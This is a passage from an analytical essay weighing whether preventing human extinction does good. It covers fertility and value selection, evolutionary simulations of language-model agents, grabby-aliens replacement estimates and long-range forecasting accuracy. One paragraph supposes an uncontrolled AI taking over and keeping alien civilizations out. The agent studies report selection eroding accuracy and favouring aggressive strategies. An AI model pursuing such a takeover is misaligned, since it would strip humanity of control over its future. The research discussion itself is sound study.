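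Whether large families come to dominate also depends on how many of their children choose to have small families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes two models by Kolk and colleagues. At the start, 80% of the population has an inherited preference for few children, and people may also copy the small families they see around them. If children take after their parents closely enough, high fertility eventually dominates. Low fertility can last only if people keep inventing new ways of life that attract others to small families.

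A simpler calculation shows how much the leavers matter. Suppose women in one group have three children each and everyone else has 1.4, that two children per woman keep a population stable, and that nobody joins the large-family group from outside:

| Children who stay in the large-family group | Change in the group's size per generation | Its eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +50% | 100% |
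| 80% | +20% | 63% |
| 60% | −10% | 25% |
| 50% | −25% | 6% |

At 60%, the group never becomes a majority, even though its members have more than twice as many children as everyone else. The whole population ends up shrinking by 10% per generation, so passing high fertility from parent to child is not enough to restore growth.

The same arithmetic applies to religious communities, which a commenter on one of Buhler's posts mentioned as groups that spread despite their demanding practices. A community whose women have four children each must keep more than half of them to grow without converts, and one whose women have six must keep more than a third. Birth rates alone therefore can't show whether a religion's values are spreading. People who leave may also keep some of its values, such as charity or a strict work ethic, but have smaller families.

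So far, people's choices have outweighed any selection for wanting children. According to *Long-term population projections*, the United Nations estimates that births per year peaked in 2014, and demographers expect the world's population to peak between 2060 and 2090. The article says nobody can predict what people would do once the population became small, so its scenarios only work out what follows if fertility stays low or rises back to replacement level. Buhler could attribute the present decline in births to the "dream time", but then it can't count as evidence for his thesis either.

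### Agents that copy success

Computer simulations can run through many generations in a few days. In recent ones, each agent is a language model following written instructions, and the experimenters replace unsuccessful agents with modified copies of successful ones.

An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents played a game in which one player gave away part of its resources and another received twice that amount. Everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent did better by keeping its own resources. Donors could see how generous the recipient and its earlier partners had recently been. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation simulation five times with each of three models.

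Cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then collapsed. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began at 44% and 47%. A small difference in initial generosity may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure.

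Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents often wrote meaner ones, so cooperation could have risen or fallen even if the experimenters had picked survivors at random. The same problem arises in studies of human values, where a value can spread because its holders have more children or because children keep shifting their parents' values in the same direction.

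*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with random removal. The experimenters gave 20 agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. New agents with altered copies of a successful agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. In a third, neutral condition, the experimenters removed two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times, and the agents never learned how the market worked or how well they had done.

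Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money. When tokens cost money instead, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though a wrong answer paid no more than a right one. Agents that write less go through fewer reasoning steps, so they make more mistakes. In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but it may reflect the agents' habit of writing more elaborate instructions when copying. Selection on tokens was strong enough to overcome any such habit. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single one of the original 20 agents.

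This is the closest experimental parallel to Bostrom's worry that competition could eliminate consciousness or enjoyment without anyone wanting it to. Selection removed a useful trait only because it was tied to a cost. But Pilgrim and colleagues set the prices and chose a task where they already knew accuracy and token use went together. At the starting average, an agent in the token market earned 100 units per round and spent 309, so its initial 1,000 units ran out in five rounds. Few human institutions punish a trait that quickly. Nobody knows whether consciousness or compassion is tied to what future competition will penalize as closely as accuracy was tied to token use here.

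### When cooperation survives

Later studies of cooperation give mixed results. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Populations of 12 agents using these strategies evolved until one attitude had taken over.

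When the three attitudes started out equally common, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Averaged over all 12, aggressive agents took over about 13% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When aggressive agents started as two thirds of the population and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, they took over about 65% of the time, close to the 67% expected by chance. Selection therefore had almost no average effect in those conditions.

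Better strategies could reduce the cooperative agents' advantage. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive agents' average payoff rose from about 60% to about 91% of what cooperative agents earned, and the aggressive agents took over in 23% of the balanced runs instead of 2%. GPT-5.4 Mini did not show a comparable shift, and cooperative agents took over 70% of its runs after the same treatment.

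Group size makes a large difference. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and who tended to copy the choices of people whose assistants earned more. The assistants played three games, in groups of either four or 64:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
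|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. If attitudes did not affect success, about half the users would be collective on average.

The public goods game helps explain the pattern. Each contribution is doubled and shared equally among everyone in the group, so a contributor gets back half of the contribution in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of contributors, who then do very well and attract imitators. If half the population contributes, one in 16 groups of four will be made up entirely of contributors, but practically no group of 64 will.

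In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can refuse to cooperate with a partner who betrayed it. In the larger games, agents see only how many others cooperated, so they can't single out those who didn't. This may be why Willis and colleagues found selfish populations where Zúñiga Bolívar mostly found cooperative ones, although the two studies also used different rules for copying. Hanson's colonists are in a similar position to agents in the larger games, since nobody can reach a competitor who has gone ahead. Bostrom's singleton would change that by making everyone answerable to a common authority.

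### The nearest test of moral concern

Cooperation is not the same as compassion. Agents can cooperate because their partners are able to reward them, but farm animals can't, and digital workers might not be able to either. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, came closer by giving agents different circles of concern in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents cared about relatives, reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return, and universal agents cared about everyone. Each run began with two agents of each type, and children always inherited their parents' type. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

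| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, and selfish ones in four. When agents couldn't see each other's types, universal agents survived every time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the reputation universal agents earned by helping everybody, which kept others from mistaking them for a threat. The result counts against the view that wider concern is always a handicap. Scarce food eliminated the kin-focused agents but not the universal ones, which also bears on how compassion survived among ancestors who lived close to subsistence.

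However, the design put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Children started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, and Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as giving their children none. A selfish lineage that looked after its children might have done much better. The numbers are also small, so the difference between six runs and four in the first setting could easily be chance.

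More importantly, even the universal agents cared only about other people. All the agents lived partly by hunting, and the simulation treated animals as food. It therefore tested whether agents benefit from caring about possible partners, but Buhler's argument is about victims who can do nothing in return.

The behaviour of language models also limits what any of these simulations can show about people or future minds. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that simple rule-based agents change by copying whoever earns more, while what emerges among language models also depends on their built-in tendencies and the wording of their prompts. Those tendencies come partly from human writing, which contains a lot of praise for fairness, so a population of such agents may turn out kind because of the text the models learned from.

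### The untested links

The links in the value selection argument have very unequal support:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Traits that help a lineage spread become more common | Good for dispersal in beetles and for token use in simulated markets |
| Selection can remove a valuable trait that nobody meant to remove | One simulation, designed so that this could happen |
| People pass on their values closely enough for selection to build up | Weak and variable for family size; not measured for concern about suffering |
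| People who care about suffering spread less than others | Not measured in people; the nearest simulation favoured wide concern, but only for possible partners |
| The resulting population has more suffering than happiness | None of the studies measured this |

Researchers could test the third and fourth links in people alive today. They would need to ask parents how much they care about suffering, including that of animals and strangers, count their children, and ask the children the same questions once they grow up. Suppose half of all adults share this concern and have 10% fewer children than the rest. If every child adopted their parents' view, the share who care would fall from 50% to about 26% in ten generations. If only a quarter of children adopted their parents' view and the others copied a randomly chosen adult, it would fall to about 43%. In this second case, the share would fall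 by less than one percentage point in the first generation, which a modest shift in public opinion could reverse.

Even a clear result for human families might not carry over to digital minds. A copied mind starts with exactly the same values as the original, and unlike a child, it doesn't have to grow up among neighbours who think differently. So the third link, which is weak in the human data, could become the strongest.

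## Astronomical evidence on who would replace humanity

Even if we could correctly forecast humanity's future values, we still wouldn't know E, the value of what follows extinction. Much of E may depend on aliens. If humanity died out, other civilizations might eventually use the stars that humans would have used. In that case, humanity's survival would be worth only the difference between what humans would do with those stars and what aliens would do with them.

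### The replacement share

The replacement share is the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that other civilizations would use if humanity died out. If H is the value humans would create per unit of resources, A the value their replacements would create, and r the replacement share, then

value of survival per unit of resources = H − r × A

Suppose H is 1 and A is 1.2. If the replacement share is 0.9, the net value of preventing extinction is 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08, a slight harm even though humanity's future would be good. If the share is 0.5, the net value is +0.4. The break-even share is H/A, about 0.83.

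If aliens would do exactly as well as humans, the formula becomes H × (1 − r), which has the same sign as H. Aliens who resemble us therefore make survival matter less, but they can't turn a benefit into a harm. If humanity's future is good, survival is harmful only if A is greater than H/r. If humanity's future is bad, survival can still be good because it keeps out aliens who would do worse. For example, if H is −1, A is −1.2 and r is 0.9, survival is worth +0.08.

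The formula leaves out anything humans might do to their neighbours, such as trading with them or fighting them.

### How far away the neighbours are

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled what they call grabby civilizations. A grabby civilization expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts unless another one displaces it. The probability that one has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is

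(t/k)^n

provided that no other has already taken the region. The model has three parameters: the power n, the timescale k, and the speed of expansion.

Estimates of the power n come from the history of life on Earth. If evolution has to complete n "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time T rises as T^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the rare planets where evolution completes every step, each step takes about the same time on average, and the time left over at the end is about as long. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, while the 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life suggest 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as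 plausible.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates k from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, by assuming that humanity could fall anywhere in the order in which grabby civilizations arise. The estimate doesn't require our descendants to become grabby. The paper compares it to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump there, which works even if you never jump.

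Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we don't see any in the sky. In their model, these civilizations control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical new one arises. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some of their territories, most of which would look larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they reach a place soon after their light does, so few young civilizations ever see one before it arrives.

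With these estimates, each grabby civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the density of galaxies Hanson and colleagues use, a civilization with a million galaxies would fill a cube about 800 million light-years across. The cube would be about 370 million light-years across for 100,000 galaxies and 2.5 billion for 30 million.

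The grabby civilizations model implies a high replacement share, though the paper does not calculate one. In the model, only other grabby civilizations stop a grabby civilization from expanding, so if humanity disappeared, its neighbours would expand into the space humanity would have taken, missing only what they reached too late.

Two other papers question whether civilizations behave like this. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, in which case the replacement share could be low even if aliens are common. Hanson and colleagues expect most civilizations not to expand, but argue that a few exceptions could have a vastly disproportionate effect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving marks visible from far away,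 so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. If so, we couldn't infer how fast they travel from the sky either, as Hanson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Our own date as evidence

Treating the date humanity appeared as evidence raises an observer selection problem, because we could only have made this observation from a time and place where a civilization like ours arose.

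Humanity does seem to have appeared oddly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If their planets are habitable for most of that time, the hard-steps rule implies that most civilizations should arise far in the future. With six hard steps and planets that stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity would be among the earliest 1% of civilizations. Grabby civilizations would explain this early date, because new civilizations could arise only before grabby ones filled the universe.

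Whether our early date is evidence for such a deadline depends on which rule of reasoning we use, and the choice is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers would be in our situation.

Two hypothetical universes have produced equally many civilizations by today. The one without a deadline will later produce 99 times as many, while the one with a deadline will later produce only the same number again. A random civilization is as early as ours 1% of the time in the first universe and 50% of the time in the second, so the self-sampling assumption favours a deadline by 50 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, our date favours neither universe, because both contain equally many civilizations in our position. That assumption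 still supports the existence of neighbours, because it favours universes where civilizations like ours are common.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the two assumptions. Under the self-indication assumption, we should be almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal sent from here could reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should be about 85% confident that there will be none. This is because planets around long-lived stars might be unable to support advanced life, in which case few civilizations would arise late and we wouldn't need a deadline to explain why we arose when we did. If we were certain that such planets could support advanced life, the self-sampling assumption would also make grabby neighbours likely.

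Both assumptions have awkward features. A commenter on Finnveden's 2019 analysis, *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, compared the hypothesis that life was certain to arise on Earth and exists nowhere else with the hypothesis that every planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first hypothesis by two to one, because it counts only observers in exactly our situation.

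Under the self-sampling assumption, Hanson and colleagues' explanation works if the group we sample from contains only civilizations that have not yet become grabby. Lorec's *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* denies that the model explains why an individual lives so early if the later aliens are also numerous and conscious. A random conscious being would then almost certainly live in one of the vast later civilizations, with or without a deadline. Our position would be less surprising if those civilizations consisted of unconscious machines, but then A would be about zero and survival would keep its full value, however much space the machines took.

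### The chance that nobody is there

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) concluded that we may well be alone. The Fermi paradox is that we expect a universe with so many stars to contain many civilizations, yet we have found none. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long civilizations last. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor.

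Sandberg and colleagues show with a toy example how misleading this can be. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is less than one in 10^43. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once.

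When they used ranges that reflected their own view of the science, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then considered several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
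| No galaxy using most of its starlight, among 100,000 surveyed | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The figures for the galaxy survey are based on an assumed 50% chance that using a whole galaxy's starlight is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilization succeeds. The selection problem also affects the settlement figures. If settlers prevent new civilizations from arising, no young civilization ever exists in a settled galaxy, so how much we can learn from being in an unsettled one depends on the rule we use to account for selection.

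Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues think the rate at which life arises on suitable planets could vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so they use a distribution with a standard deviation of 50. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, they find a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The width of that distribution is a judgment call. When they instead combined other researchers' published guesses at random, the chance was 10%.

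This analysis does not directly contradict the grabby aliens model, because it does not account for when humanity appeared or for the fact that observers exist only where life arose. Cook started from a prior similar to the one based on published guesses. Depending on which of two selection rules he applied, he ended up either nearly certain that we will have neighbours or 85% confident that we won't. So far, the choice of rule affects the answer more than any astronomical observation does.

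Humanity could also have no replacements even if it is not alone in the observable universe. According to Cook, we can still affect about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume, and civilizations outside that region may be too far away to take over much of humanity's share.

### From probabilities to a share

In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché used Cook's and Finnveden's results to estimate the replacement share. His best guess, based on Cook's simulations, is 84% or more. His conservative figure of 64% comes from Finnveden's finding that 36% of the resources used by a civilization from Earth would otherwise go unused.

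At 84%, survival would do harm only if the replacements created at least 19% more value per unit of resources than humans would. At 64%, they would have to create about 56% more.

Both estimates also depend on decision theory. Riché assumes that our choices count as evidence about what exact copies of us choose elsewhere in a very large universe, and that we should take this into account. Under a purely causal theory, he finds the idea that others would take most of humanity's share "mostly incorrect". An invented example shows how the same astronomy can lead to such different answers:

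| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Civilizations exactly like ours | 1 | 100 |
| Part of its reachable region that each would use | 100% | 10% |
| Replacement share | 0% | 95% |

Someone who counts only the effects of their own civilization should weight each universe by the resources at stake for it. These are ten times greater in the sparse universe, so the average replacement share is about 9%. The replacements would then have to be more than 11 times as good as humans for humanity's survival to do harm. Someone who also counts the copies has 100 civilizations to count in the crowded universe, each with a tenth of the resources. The crowded universe therefore gets ten times the weight, and the average share is about 86%.

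Riché mentions two complications. The share would be higher, even under a causal theory, if another intelligent species evolved on Earth and took humanity's place. But resources may decay before distant civilizations arrive, which would lower the share.

### Would the replacements be like us?

Riché also suggests that space-faring civilizations would produce similar value per unit of resources. He assumes that humanity is probably typical unless we have evidence otherwise, and adds that selection narrows the range of minds that shape a civilization's expansion.

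He describes this selection as a series of races, each won by whatever leads most quickly to a space-faring civilization. Life based on carbon and water probably beats life based on other chemistries, because its ingredients are abundant and versatile. Planets must be large enough to keep an atmosphere but not so large that the atmosphere blocks light. The winning species probably lives on land, has a large brain and learns from others. Within that species, regions with plentiful food and energy outgrow the rest, as do countries that reward science and trade. Companies that sell digital products then gain the money and computing power to build advanced AI, and a small group, perhaps 10 to 10,000 people, decides what the AI is like.

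Riché expects evolution to push in the same direction. Wherever animals need food and safety, they may evolve something like pleasure and pain, and wherever they depend on each other, they may evolve norms of fairness and punish cheats. He also expects some civilizations to fail through causes such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, exhausted resources, economic stagnation and a gradual loss of intelligence. He expects such failures to be more common among slow or uncooperative civilizations, but considers this effect weaker than that of the races.

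All of this comes from one example. Riché gives no arguments against similarity, and at each stage the predicted winner looks much like the winner on Earth. Even if he is right about brains and economies, values could still differ greatly. People share a biochemistry, a planet and a species, but disagree about whether the suffering of a chicken matters. Riché replies that we understand so little about what makes a civilization's distant future good that we should expect as much from aliens as from humans, unless we have strong evidence that humans are unusual. That supports giving H and A the same expected value, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

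If the two are equal and the replacement share is 84%, preventing human extinction has only 16% of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. Riché concludes that reducing the risks from nuclear and biological weapons may be at least 84% less important, relative to AI alignment, than it would otherwise seem. Alien neighbours don't reduce the value of alignment in the same way because, as Buhler noted, an uncontrolled AI might keep them out. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* thought that even an AI that cares only about paperclips would probably become grabby. If such an AI created nothing of value and kept the aliens out, preventing its takeover would be worth H, about six times as much as preventing an extinction that left space open to the aliens.

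There is some reason to expect the replacements to do better than humans, because they would all have survived the dangers of advanced technology and a humanity that needed replacing would not have. If humans died in a war that other species avoided, those species might be better at cooperating. The evidence would be weaker if humanity had been unlucky, and extinction by asteroid would not be evidence about human character at all. Cooperating among themselves also wouldn't make aliens kind to animals or digital minds.

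The replacements could also be much worse by human standards. Writers on alien values have imagined species devoted to sorting pebbles into correct heaps. If there is a 50% chance that the replacements would create nothing of value, then at a share of 84% they would have to be almost 2.4 times as good as humans in the remaining cases for human survival to do harm. One reader also objected to Riché that people can steer humanity's future but not an alien one, so there is a chance of raising H but not A.

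Value selection, as Buhler argued, would act on aliens too, so it gives little reason to expect a difference in either direction.

### What astronomers could find

Several discoveries would change the estimates of the replacement share:

| Discovery | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Life on another planet with a separate origin from ours | Raises it, by ruling out extremely low rates for the origin of life |
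| Evidence that planets of long-lived stars can support complex life | Raises it under the self-sampling assumption |
| Evidence that those planets are barren | Lowers it under the self-sampling assumption |
| Faint circular borders between regions of the sky | Raises it, and would help to measure the speed of expansion |
| An alien artifact on the Moon | Raises it, and suggests that expansion can be hard to see |
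| No signs of large-scale energy use in many more galaxies | Lowers it, though not if expansion is quiet |

Hanson and colleagues predict circular borders around alien territories if those territories look only slightly different from empty space. Davies and Wagner propose searching existing photographs of the lunar surface for artifacts, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* endorses their proposal.

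Waiting for a bright alien frontier to appear is much less promising. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, Cook found about a one in 20 million chance that light from a grabby civilization will reach us in the next hundred years, and a median wait of 1.5 billion years.

Estimates of A would hardly change. If alien machinery dimmed a galaxy, astronomers could work out how much energy the aliens use, but not whether any of them are conscious, or whether the conscious ones are glad to be alive. Astronomers might one day watch two alien territories meet and see whether the border holds, but nobody has suggested what they should look for to find out how aliens treat creatures that can't fight back. Aliens might describe their morals in a message, but we would have no independent evidence that the description was true.

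## The record of long-range forecasts and of expert debate

Nobody alive today will see how humanity's distant descendants behave, and telescopes won't show whether aliens are kind, so estimates of S and E rest on people's judgment. One way to decide how far to trust that judgment is to check how accurate similar judgments have been on questions whose answers are now known.

### When to trust an intuition

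Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. But they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier cases.

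Expert intuition can work only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict reliably what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions and could spot infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. People who pick stocks don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

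A forecaster's confidence is no substitute for checking forecasts against results. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Judgments about whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm meet neither condition. Nobody has observed even one civilization over a million years, and learning what good futures have in common would require observing many.

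Writers on this subject make explicit arguments, and critics can check the individual steps. But deciding how much each consideration counts, as Anthis did when he scored his 23 arguments, still relies on intuition. Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is often "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, a philosopher may be excellent at finding invalid steps, having learned from years of criticism, and no better than anyone else at weighing the premises.

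Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected them. People who write about the far future soon learn whether readers admire an argument but never whether it was right, so they may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

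In noisy fields, simple formulas often do better than experts. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63, tied in 65 and did worse in 8. Formulas do better mainly because they apply weak cues consistently. But building one requires a measurable outcome and a set of similar cases. Anthis could add up his scores consistently, but he had no past cases to check them against.

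Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting impossible. They based this on a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, when few of the study's forecasts for ten years or more had come due. Results for its forecasts of up to 25 years have since become available.

### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They counted people as experts on a subject if it had been a large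 part of their career or, in 1997, they had written about it.

The Brier score measures the error of a forecast as

(f − x)²

where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table also shows the score for a rule that always gives the actual frequency of change. That rule is hard to beat, because nobody could have known the frequency in advance.

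| Subject and horizon | Frequency of change | Frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

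The nuclear experts clearly beat both the rule and the other forecasters at 10 and 25 years. This refutes the strongest claim, that long-range political forecasting is always impossible. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew over time about 2.5 times as fast.

In the published counts, leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%, nuclear experts gave better than even odds to about 74% of the changes that happened and to only 2% of those that didn't. Border experts did so for 37% of the changes that happened, with a false-alarm rate similar to that of the nuclear experts. If someone could detect sign-flipping considerations as reliably as the nuclear experts detected new nuclear powers, they would be right about two times out of three when convinced, compared with about one time in six in the opening false-alarm calculation.

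But the nuclear experts' successes came from just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think people might be able to reproduce such forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it fears for its existence. Experts could learn which questions to ask from countries that had already built bombs or given up trying, but there is no comparable list of civilizations that turned out well or badly.

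The questions may also have been easy. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how well the forecasters separated changes that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On nuclear status over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The article attributes such high scores to both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

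The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the following 25 years. Proliferation experts gave an average of 11%, and the others gave 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

Twenty-five years of peace are weak evidence about who understood the risk. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of peace throughout would still have been 0.95^25, or about 28%. A risk close to zero would have made peace only about 3.6 times as likely. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the low estimates had been wrong.

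The two groups nearly agreed on the more distant forecasts, so knowing which did better up to 2022 doesn't help with those either. They put the chance of nuclear use within 50 years at 29% and 30%, and within 100 years at 40% and 42%.

People's general outlook did predict their forecasts. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected more danger, and this correlation rose from 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for the hundred-year ones. With only 34 people, the increase could be partly due to chance. Still, it makes sense that people rely more on their outlook when they have fewer specifics to go on, and someone judging the next million years has hardly any.

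Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves beyond the data and projected that forecasts about borders would be no better than 50-50 guesses soon after 50 years, while nuclear experts would still do better than that after 100. The projection assumes that the world keeps changing as it did between 1988 and 2022, and the researchers caution that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

### Why older forecasts are hard to learn from

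A larger record would help, and people have been publishing long-range forecasts for decades. Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for such a record and found that most of the old forecasts are hard to score (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how reliable. Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so counting their successes doesn't show how good they were. Someone who was right half the time has a good record if they were 50% confident in each forecast, but a bad one if they were 90% confident. It is also hard to tell how difficult the questions were, because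 there is rarely a simple forecasting method to compare the forecasters with. Most forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their answers.

Muehlhauser also commissioned researchers who had evaluated older long-range forecasts to do a new study, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. He concluded that the evidence from past forecasts is too poor to show whether long-range forecasting works.

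Claims that the future will be good or bad on balance share most of these defects. They have no date, no agreed measure and usually no probability. Both sides could improve on this by forecasting intermediate outcomes. For example, people who expect moral concern to widen and people who expect it to shrink could each give a probability that there will be fewer factory-farmed animals per person in 2050 than today. Scoring these forecasts wouldn't settle whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, but it would test an assumption that both sides rely on.

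### How influence fades

Some actions might have lasting effects even if nobody can forecast the far future in detail. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how long those effects would have to last for work on existential risk to be worth its cost. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent existential catastrophe would slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilization still exists in a thousand years, when his "far future" begins.

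After that, something may cancel the effect. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that the money had saved. Or, if the money had failed to save it, another civilization could evolve or arrive from elsewhere. In both cases the world no longer depends on whether the intervention worked. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the expected value of the intervention is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

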